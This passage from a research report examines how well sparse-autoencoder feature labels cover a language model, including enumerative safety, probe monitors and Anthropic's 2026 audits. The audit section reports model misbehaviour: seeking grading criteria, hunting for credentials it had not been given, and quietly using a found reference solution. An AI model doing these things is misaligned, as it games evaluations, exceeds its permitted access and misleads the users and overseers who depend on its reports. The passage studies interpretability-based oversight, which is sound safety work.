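| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

In the deeper layer, features missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English, and missed Cyrillic-script Serbian 1.35 times as often as Latin-script Serbian. One feature labelled "political leaders" responded to a sentence about the Chinese leader Hu in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian. In general, features more often missed the forms that are probably rarer in the model's training data.

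The fourfold gap is partly a result of how the features were selected. Every feature had already responded to the same sentence in English and Russian, which makes misses in those languages less likely, so Karne treats the cross-language figures as upper bounds. The test also covered only the last token of each sentence. A translation may end with a different word, so a feature could count as a miss even if it had been active earlier in the sentence. Neither problem favours one Serbian alphabet over the other, so the 1.35 ratio is the more reliable finding.

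In a manual check of some of the features that missed, the labels were mostly accurate for the features' strongest examples. These labels could pass an ordinary test, and a user relying on them to search Serbian text would see no warning in their wording. The model may still have represented the missing meaning through another, more general feature, but the study did not examine this.

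## Do overseers need to understand the features that were left out?

That depends on what overseers are trying to do. To prove that a model will never behave in some way, they would need a complete account of what it represents, and leaving even a few features unlabelled would break the proof. They may need only one well-labelled feature to find the cause of a known problem, even if nobody understands the rest.

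### Listing everything a model represents

Enumerative safety is the plan of listing all of a model's features and checking each one for danger. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the Anthropic study that demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks, presents this as a main reason to undo superposition. Researchers who could go through every feature might be able to show that a model lacks certain mechanisms, and might notice dangers nobody thought to look for.

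Ordinary testing can't establish that a model will never lie, as Olah (2023) explains in *Interpretability Dreams*. Tests measure average behaviour on a sample, but that claim covers every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in the tests. A complete set of features might give researchers something finite to check instead, though Olah calls this idea vague and highly speculative. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has expressed a similar hope that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and find out what dangerous knowledge a model has.

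The argument needs four premises:

1. The dangerous behaviour can't occur without at least one recognisably dangerous feature.
2. The dictionary contains every feature that the model uses.
3. Every feature has a label accurate enough to show whether it is dangerous.
4. No label describes anything dangerous.

If all four premises are true, the model can't produce the behaviour. But reconstruction error makes the second premise false, and features with missing or poor labels make the third false, so overseers can conclude only that no labelled feature looks dangerous.

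A weaker, probabilistic argument might survive. Suppose overseers start with a probability π that the model has a dangerous feature, and that such a feature would be in the unlabelled remainder with probability u. If they search the labelled features and find nothing, and the labels are reliable, the probability falls to

πu / (πu + 1 − π)

If π is 50%, the search lowers the probability to 1% when u is 1%, to 23% when u is 30%, and only to 47% when u is 90%. A headline percentage of 99% means u is 1% only if the dictionary misses nothing and dangerous features are as easy to label as any others.

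The first premise is doubtful even if no features are left out. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that individual features are neither good nor bad. A feature for guns may only mean that the model can recognise guns. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, would probably draw on features for the date, the location and what users need, which a harmless model also needs.

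A more basic doubt is whether everything a model computes consists of features that people could name. Smith and colleagues write in their March 2025 update that it is unclear whether a model contains a set of true, human-understandable concepts. For example, a model might flatter its users because of thousands of small word preferences picked up in training, without having a feature for flattery. Someone who read every feature label would find nothing wrong. If much of a model's behaviour arises like this, a larger dictionary still won't capture all of it, because the missing parts aren't features.

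### Are dangerous features harder to label?

We might expect u to be higher for dangerous features than for ordinary ones, because dangerous features may be rare, depend on context or be hard to name. The evidence for this is suggestive but limited.

The most straightforward reason a dictionary might lack an important feature is that the concept is rare in the text. Templeton and colleagues found that their dictionaries tended to miss such concepts. A large dictionary will probably have features for deception in general, which is a common subject, but a secret phrase that triggers harmful behaviour could be far rarer. There may also be nothing to find in advance. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argues that a model that has never had an opportunity to seize power need not have planned for one, but might still take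 it if one arose. On this view, no sample of ordinary text would activate the relevant features.

Whether overseers need to understand the omitted features depends on the context. In the clearest example, error nodes kept Ameisen and colleagues from tracing the model's refusal of a disguised request for password-stealing software. The unlabelled remainder contained something that matters for safety, though this is only one prompt.

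An experiment by Smith and colleagues gives the best evidence that a safety-relevant property can be hard to name. They tested whether features of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B could be used to identify prompts in which the user wants to do harm. Their baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations using labelled examples. They trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. Some of the test prompts only looked harmful, for instance because they asked the model to find synonyms in a harmful request rather than carry it out.

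The linear probe had an AUC above 0.999 on the new prompts, where guessing would score 0.5, so the activations clearly contained the information. The best single features did worse, even after the researchers adapted the dictionaries to chat data. Classifiers using five or more features came much closer to the probe, but generally still did slightly worse.

The researchers also trained a probe on the dictionary's reconstruction instead of the real activations. This lowered performance by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on new ones. The reconstruction error therefore probably contained some of the information needed for the new prompts, and a test on familiar prompts alone would hardly have shown the loss.

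Smith and colleagues point out that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the dictionary didn't miss a feature for it and the probe is combining many other concepts. The good results with five or more features fit that explanation. But a reader searching the labels for "harmful intent" would have the same difficulty either way.

However, many safety-related concepts do get usable labels. In its audits of 2026 models, described below, Anthropic found features for strategic manipulation, bypassing security, and guilt over wrongdoing. But its researchers were mostly looking for features on a list of known concerns, so their successes don't show how many others they missed. None of these results provides an estimate of u. Researchers could estimate it by training dangerous behaviours into a range of models and counting how often a labelled feature reveals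 them.

### Why Google DeepMind gave SAEs lower priority

The harmful-intent experiment was part of a wider test of whether SAEs were worth the effort that DeepMind's interpretability team and others had put into them. The team reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with ambitious goals, researchers should already be able to use them for something that simpler methods couldn't easily do. Smith and colleagues had expected a classifier based on a few interpretable features to handle unfamiliar prompts better, because it would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data, but it handled them worse.

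They write that this result was disheartening but would not have changed their direction on its own. Other groups had found that SAEs did poorly against simpler methods for classifying text, steering models and removing knowledge from them. Most of the successes were in narrow or contrived settings. SAEs also had known faults, such as missing some features and having others that fail to activate on relevant text. The team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to bring a major advance soon and turned, at least in the short term, to other work such as studying deliberately deceptive models.

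The team gave SAE research lower priority but still expected SAEs to be useful for investigating mysterious failures. It had already used them to find a problem in the data for the same project. Features that distinguished harmful from harmless prompts turned out to be responding to differences in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. The researchers cleaned the data, which probably also helped the linear probe that beat the SAEs. Google DeepMind also continued to supply SAEs as tools, releasing Gemma Scope 2 nine months later.

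### The case for partial understanding

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disagreed with part of this reasoning in an exchange with the DeepMind researchers. He argued that even a perfect dictionary, with every feature understandable and nothing missing, might not beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. In his view, the experiment therefore tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, rather than whether the dictionary is complete. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but the size of the gap suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Members of the DeepMind team also disagreed with each other about how much weight the experiment deserved.

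Marks accepted that people who had valued SAEs as a step towards enumerative safety should now be much less optimistic. But Marks had never been convinced that exhaustive, highly accurate interpretability would be much more useful than a vague, approximate kind, and argued that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, the vague kind should be useful already.

Marks assigned only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering problems nobody had anticipated, and most of the rest to controlling how a model reaches its answers when no data can separate the good reasons from the bad ones. For example, a model may answer with what it represents as true or with what it predicts a person would believe. If the two always match in the available data, testing the model's answers can't show which it is giving.

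The main demonstration used a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies. Gender and profession are correlated in its training data, so the classifier learns to rely on gender. Marks and colleagues removed this bias by switching off features that people judged to be about gender, without using any examples that went against the correlation. The method needs good labels only for the features that the classifier uses. If one gender feature had been unlabelled, some of the bias would have remained, but switching off the others would still have reduced it.

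Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks acknowledged that the task was therefore easier than it had seemed, which made success on harder cases less certain. Another participant doubted that the problem would arise much in practice if people put as much effort into better data as into interpretability.

By the end, the two sides nearly agreed. A DeepMind researcher compared SAEs to clustering, a standard way of finding groups in data, and thought SAEs could suggest useful hypotheses about a model's behaviour. The researcher still doubted whether they do this better than methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs, which need fewer resources and are often good enough. Neel Nanda has argued more generally for partial knowledge, telling 80,000 Hours that people who understand a potentially dangerous thing are probably safer than people who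 don't.

Marks's argument is convincing for investigations, where a wrong or missing label wastes time but other evidence can correct it. It doesn't support claims that a model will never do something, because even a list that is 99% complete leaves out features that could cause the behaviour. The risk is that overseers will use a tool that is good at finding clues and then treat a lack of clues as evidence that the model is safe.

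### Do better labels make a dictionary more useful?

If partial understanding is useful, dictionaries with better labels might work better in practice. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tested this for steering by training 90 dictionaries of about 16,000 features each, across three models, five designs and six levels of L0. Each dictionary got an interpretability score from the SAEBench labelling test and a steering score based on 100 of its features.

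To measure steering, the researchers strengthened a feature while the model responded to an instruction. A language model then rated the response from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the feature's concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

C, I and F are the ratings for concept, instruction and fluency. A response rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero. Steering worked poorly for most features, and each model's average score was between 0.13 and 0.17.

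The correlation between interpretability and steering scores was positive but weak, with a Kendall's τ of 0.298. This statistic is the share of pairs of dictionaries that the two scores rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The more interpretable of two dictionaries was therefore also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The average combines very different results for sparse and less sparse dictionaries. At an L0 of about 50, τ was 0.54, but it fell to 0.18 at 160 and was slightly negative at 520 and 820. Half of the dictionaries had an L0 of 320 or more, which is above the usual range, so the average may understate the link for dictionaries in normal use. But each L0 level had only 15 dictionaries, and only the result at 50 was clearly different from zero.

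The researchers then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, which roughly doubled the steering scores. The percentage improvement had almost no correlation with interpretability (τ of −0.07). The study concludes that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective steering features. This conclusion is too strong, because the same gain is a larger percentage for a dictionary that started with a low score. A better test would compare interpretability with the steering scores after selection.

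For an overseer, the study mainly shows that a dictionary's average label score is a weak guide to what its features can do. The study doesn't test how well labels help people find the cause of a problem, a use that both Marks and the DeepMind team thought most promising or at least plausible.

### What laboratory audits covered in 2026

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes on tests of its new models, show how a developer uses features. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic trained an SAE on one layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Researchers identified features for a prepared list of concerns, including deception, distress and awareness of being tested, and added others they noticed while reading transcripts.

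They periodically sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and flagged those in which the activity of one of these features was in the top 1% compared with a reference set. Claude models grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered out innocent cases, such as fiction about deception. People then read the most worrying ones. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched its files for the criteria used to grade its work.

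This procedure produces clues, so it can work with only a small part of a dictionary. The card's description of the method doesn't give the number of features, the share with usable labels or the reconstruction error. These figures wouldn't affect the cases that the audit found, but readers need them to judge how much to infer from the absence of other findings.

The audit also shows that a correct label may reveal little about a feature's effect. In one session, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials that nobody had given it, and a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Strengthening this feature often made the model refuse to continue rather than act more recklessly, while suppressing it led the model to do the task by ordinary means. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative attitude towards it.

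By June, the method had changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that researchers trained probes for a set of concerns chosen in advance, and used natural language autoencoders to investigate what the probes flagged. The card describes its coverage as much more comprehensive than before, because the probes ran on every transcript during most of the later training. Coverage here refers to the transcripts monitored, not to how much of the model's activity anyone can explain. A probe for dishonesty checks only for dishonesty, even if it runs on every transcript.

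A monitor can find things its designers weren't looking for. A probe for boredom flagged a transcript in which the model had found a reference solution in a project's history and used it without telling the user. Written descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it was presenting this as good engineering. Anthropic warns that such descriptions can be hallucinated, and that they show which concepts the model associates with a situation but not whether it is acting on them.

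Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes its analysis of the model's internals in a section on how reliable the alignment assessment is. Its summary of that assessment relies on behavioural tests, monitoring of real use and external testing. It also raises the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

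Behavioural tests can also mislead, because a model may suspect that it is being tested, and this gives developers a reason to keep examining internals. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the 5.2 models, released in November, voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company says it combines interpretability with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing.

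## How could a summary report what it could not label?

A summary could give the counts behind its percentage, including how many features could not be scored. Suppose a team trains a dictionary of 100,000 features and runs it on 10 million tokens of web text. 10,000 features never activate, and another 20,000 activate too seldom for the team to score them. The team labels a random sample of 400 from the other 70,000 and counts a label as passing if it scores at least 0.7 on a balanced detection test. If 280 labels pass, the pass rate is 70%, which implies that about 49,000 of the dictionary's 100,000 features would pass.

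The team could truthfully report that it labelled 70% of eligible features, 54% of live ones (49,000 of 90,000) or 49% of all features. The 70% is the success rate among features the team could test. The 54% counts all 20,000 untested rare features as failures. If they would all have passed with more text, the share of live features would be 77%, so the most accurate statement about live features is a range of 54% to 77%.

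### The full report

The invented report has these lines:

| Line | Result |
|---|---|
| Dead features | 10,000 |
| Features too rare to score | 20,000 |
| Eligible features | 70,000 |
| Labels that pass | 70% of eligible features, 54% of live ones, 49% of all |
| Frequency-weighted share | 55% of the features active on an average token |
| Loss added by the reconstruction | 0.10 |
| Random baseline: the same test on a dictionary for a randomised copy of the model | 40% of eligible features pass |
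| The same test with labels swapped between features | 3% pass |

Researchers have already recommended several of these lines. Smith and colleagues recommend plotting frequency-weighted scores beside unweighted ones, and Heap and colleagues call for routine comparisons with randomised models. Korznikov and colleagues don't recommend a format, but they follow good practice by giving their cut-off for dead features (active on fewer than one token in a million) and the share of dead features in each kind of dictionary. The example adds a side-by-side list of the three denominators, a separate count of rare features, and the added loss next to the label scores.

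*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026), the source of the swapped labels, also recommends reporting the best score a rule can get without using the label. Chen examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random GPT-2 features. In 91% of the activating excerpts, the strongest activation was on the middle token. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was highlighted had an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels.

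Neuronpedia doesn't store the highlights, so Chen reconstructed them from code. But a rule that only counted highlighted tokens depended less on this reconstruction and still reached 0.969. Chen found no sign that the scorers had used the middle-token clue, though very few test items could have shown this. The problem can be fixed. On excerpts cut at random positions, one commercial scorer's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations with the right labels and 0.013 with swapped ones.

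### Why the lines don't multiply into one share

Some of the percentages can be multiplied together because each is a share of the group before it. In the example, 90% of features are live, 78% of those are eligible, and 70% of those pass, so about 49% of all features pass.

The other lines aren't nested in this way. The frequency-weighted share counts activations, whatever their effect on the output. The added loss is an amount, not a share. Even if a team converted it into a fraction of loss recovered, say 98%, it would not be justified in multiplying that by 55% and claiming to understand 54% of the layer, because the report doesn't show whether the well-labelled features are the ones that keep the loss low.

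The trained model may use some of the same easily labelled features as the randomised one, so subtracting the baseline's 40% from 70% does not leave 30% that is really understood.

A more direct measurement would rebuild the activations from only the features that pass and record how much the loss rises. The team would then have to score all 70,000 eligible features instead of 400. The rise in loss would still only measure how well the passing features preserve the model's predictions, not how well anyone understands those features.

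### How far off could the 70% be?

For a random sample of n features with a pass rate p, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.7 and n = 400, the standard error is 0.023, so the interval is 70% plus or minus 4.5 points, or 65.5% to 74.5%. That corresponds to 51% to 58% of live features and 46% to 52% of all features. If two dictionaries are each sampled at 400 features and have pass rates near 70%, a difference of less than about six points could easily be chance.

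The sample is much less informative about uncommon kinds of feature. If none of the 400 sampled features has some worrying property, about 525 features in the eligible part of the dictionary could still have it. At that rate (0.75%), a sample of 400 would include none of them about 5% of the time.

This interval covers only the choice of features. The language model that judges the labels also makes mistakes, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to allow for them by comparing some of its verdicts with people's. If q₁ is the share of good labels that the judge passes and q₀ is the share of bad labels that it fails, the corrected pass rate is

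θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose the judge passes 95 of 100 labels that people consider good and 40 of 100 that they consider bad. The corrected rate is then (0.7 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.6 + 0.95 − 1), or about 55%. The interval also widens, to roughly 42% to 67%, because q₀ and q₁ are estimates. A judge this lenient is plausible, since the score-only rule in the DECODE study passed 58% of incoherent features. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also recommends that reports state which sources of randomness an interval covers, and warns against reusing one model's correction for another without justification.

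The excerpts are another source of error. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features repeatedly with different random draws of examples. They measured consistency by the intraclass correlation,

ICC = between-feature variance / (between-feature variance + within-feature variance)

which is 1 if every feature keeps its score from draw to draw. For detection, the ICC was 0.18 on Pythia 160M and 0.07 on Apertus 8B, another open model, where the researchers treat anything below 0.5 as poor. The ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as chance would predict. Averages were much steadier. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text.

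The reported percentage of features that pass can therefore be reproducible even when the list of those features isn't. The study's text samples were small (320,000 tokens each), and larger ones might give steadier scores. Van der Ben and colleagues ask researchers to report the text they used, how they selected examples, the number of random draws, the explainer, and at least one measure of stability.

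### Is the feature poor, or only its label?

The 120 failed labels in the example could reflect bad features or bad explanations. The intruder test of Paulo and Belrose can help to separate the two because it uses no written label. The team could run it on the same 400 features and publish both results:

| | Label passes | Label fails |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the intruder test | 250 | 45 |
| Fails the intruder test | 30 | 75 |

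The 45 features at the top right have examples that visibly belong together, so a better explainer might help. The 75 below them may have no pattern, may depend on longer text, or may be easier to describe by their effect on the output. The 30 features at the bottom left need a second look, since their labels may be too broad. Such disagreements are likely in practice, since people's intruder scores had a correlation of only 0.50 with detection scores across the 56 features that Paulo and Belrose tested.

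Jedryszek and Crook examined weaknesses in the intruder test itself in their protein study. On features known to be good, the judge identified the intruder in only 17% of trials when limited to 16 tokens of output, but in 97% when allowed 512. Without this check, a researcher would have attributed the failures to the features. The highlighting can also give away the answer. When the intruder's highlights were in random positions, a rule that used only their positions was right 80% of the time. Copying a real pattern of highlights onto the intruder reduced this to 20%, which is chance.

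Passing the test doesn't show that the judge found the right pattern, either. A simple rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids did slightly better than the judge, and it passed 16 of the 17 features the judge passed. When the intruder had the same main amino acid as the other examples, the judge did no better than guessing. Jedryszek and Crook therefore recommend testing for a subtler property with intruders that match the other examples on the obvious one.

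Paulo and Belrose also tried a test that uses no label and needs much less compute. It checks whether a small embedding model places a feature's examples close together. The scores were mostly near chance and agreed less well with people's scores, probably because the embedding model is not very sensitive to which token is active.

Further categories can show what is wrong with a label. *FADE* scores each label on clarity (whether text written from the label activates the feature), responsiveness (whether natural text that fits the label activates it), purity (whether strong activations occur only on text that fits the label) and faithfulness (whether strengthening the feature makes the model write about the concept). One feature responds to the phrase "under someone's belt" but is labelled "belt". It scores low on clarity and high on responsiveness and purity, which suggests that the label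 needs more detail. A feature for "each" that also responds to many unrelated words scores low on purity, and rewording the label wouldn't fix that.

These categories take time to assign. Sorting the 233 reference features in the DECODE study took about eight hours, so the 120 failures here would take about four. The protein study's intruder test cost $28.76 for 141 features. At that rate, 400 features would cost about $80 and all 70,000 about $14,000. The judge wrote longer answers about ambiguous features, so these cost more to test, and a team on a tight budget has a reason to leave them out.

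### How a team could improve the figures without understanding more

The choice of text can change which features are eligible. In the experiments by van der Ben and colleagues, 258 of the sampled Pythia features activated at least once on the Pile but only 215 on Wikipedia, and requiring ten activating examples removed 51% of the features on Apertus. If the invented team switches to text on which 10,000 of its failing features rarely activate, the pass rate rises to 49,000 out of 60,000 eligible features, or 82%, while the share of all features that pass stays at 49%. But the team could inflate the share of all features too, by deleting the 30,000 dead and rare features before publishing, which would make all three percentages 70%.

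Researchers can also raise the figure by choosing the pass mark after seeing the results. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for fixing numerical thresholds in advance, so that researchers can't quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one. For *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a study of circuits in GPT-2, the researchers committed to their plan before the main run and drafted an abstract for either outcome. Fixing the pass mark still leaves other choices open. Jedryszek and Crook set theirs in advance but chose which features to sample after seeing earlier results.

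Publishing the distribution of scores makes the pass mark matter less. In the example, it might look like this:

| Detection score | Features |
|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 60 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 60 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 100 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 110 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 70 |

Readers can see that 85% of features would pass with a pass mark of 0.6, and 45% with one of 0.8. *FADE* shows full distributions because scores vary so much between features that an average can mislead.

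Splitting dense features mainly inflates the frequency-weighted share. Suppose 60 features are active on an average token and 33 of them pass, which gives the 55% in the report. The failures include 50 dense features, each active on 30% of tokens, so together they account for 15 of the 60. A new penalty splits each of them into 100 narrow features whose labels pass. The weighted share rises to 48 out of 60, or 80%, although the dictionary may represent the same information as before. The plain share of eligible features rises only to 72%. Comparing the new features' directions with those of the old dense ones could reveal the split, which would not be visible in any of the scores.

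The remaining lines can be manipulated in similar ways. A team can reduce the added loss by allowing more active features per token, so it should also report L0. It can make its dictionary look better by choosing a weak baseline, such as the random-vector control of Heap and colleagues. It can also raise the ICC by adding some features that are very easy to label and some that are hopeless, because this increases the variance between features without making any single score more stable.

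### Should weak labels stay visible?

The best reason to publish low-scoring labels with their scores is that some are right. In the protein study, for example, the zinc feature's label was right but missed the pass mark. Scores also change with the choice of excerpts, so a label just below the pass mark might pass with different ones. And if a website hides a failed label, users may not realise that the feature exists.

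One reason to hide weak labels is that a label influences how people read the examples. In the DECODE study, one expert read a summary of the labels before the excerpts, and later reversed three judgements because of this. The two experts who read the excerpts first had no such reversals. Kim and colleagues recommend showing the evidence before the explanation. The evidence for this effect is thin, since it comes from one person and three features, and the labels weren't necessarily weak. Another reason is that weak labels turn up in searches, where users may not check the score.

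A summary can hide a label and still show its feature. A website could show the feature's excerpts first and reveal a weak label and its score on request, while keeping the feature in every count. Searches could leave out weak labels by default but show how many were omitted.
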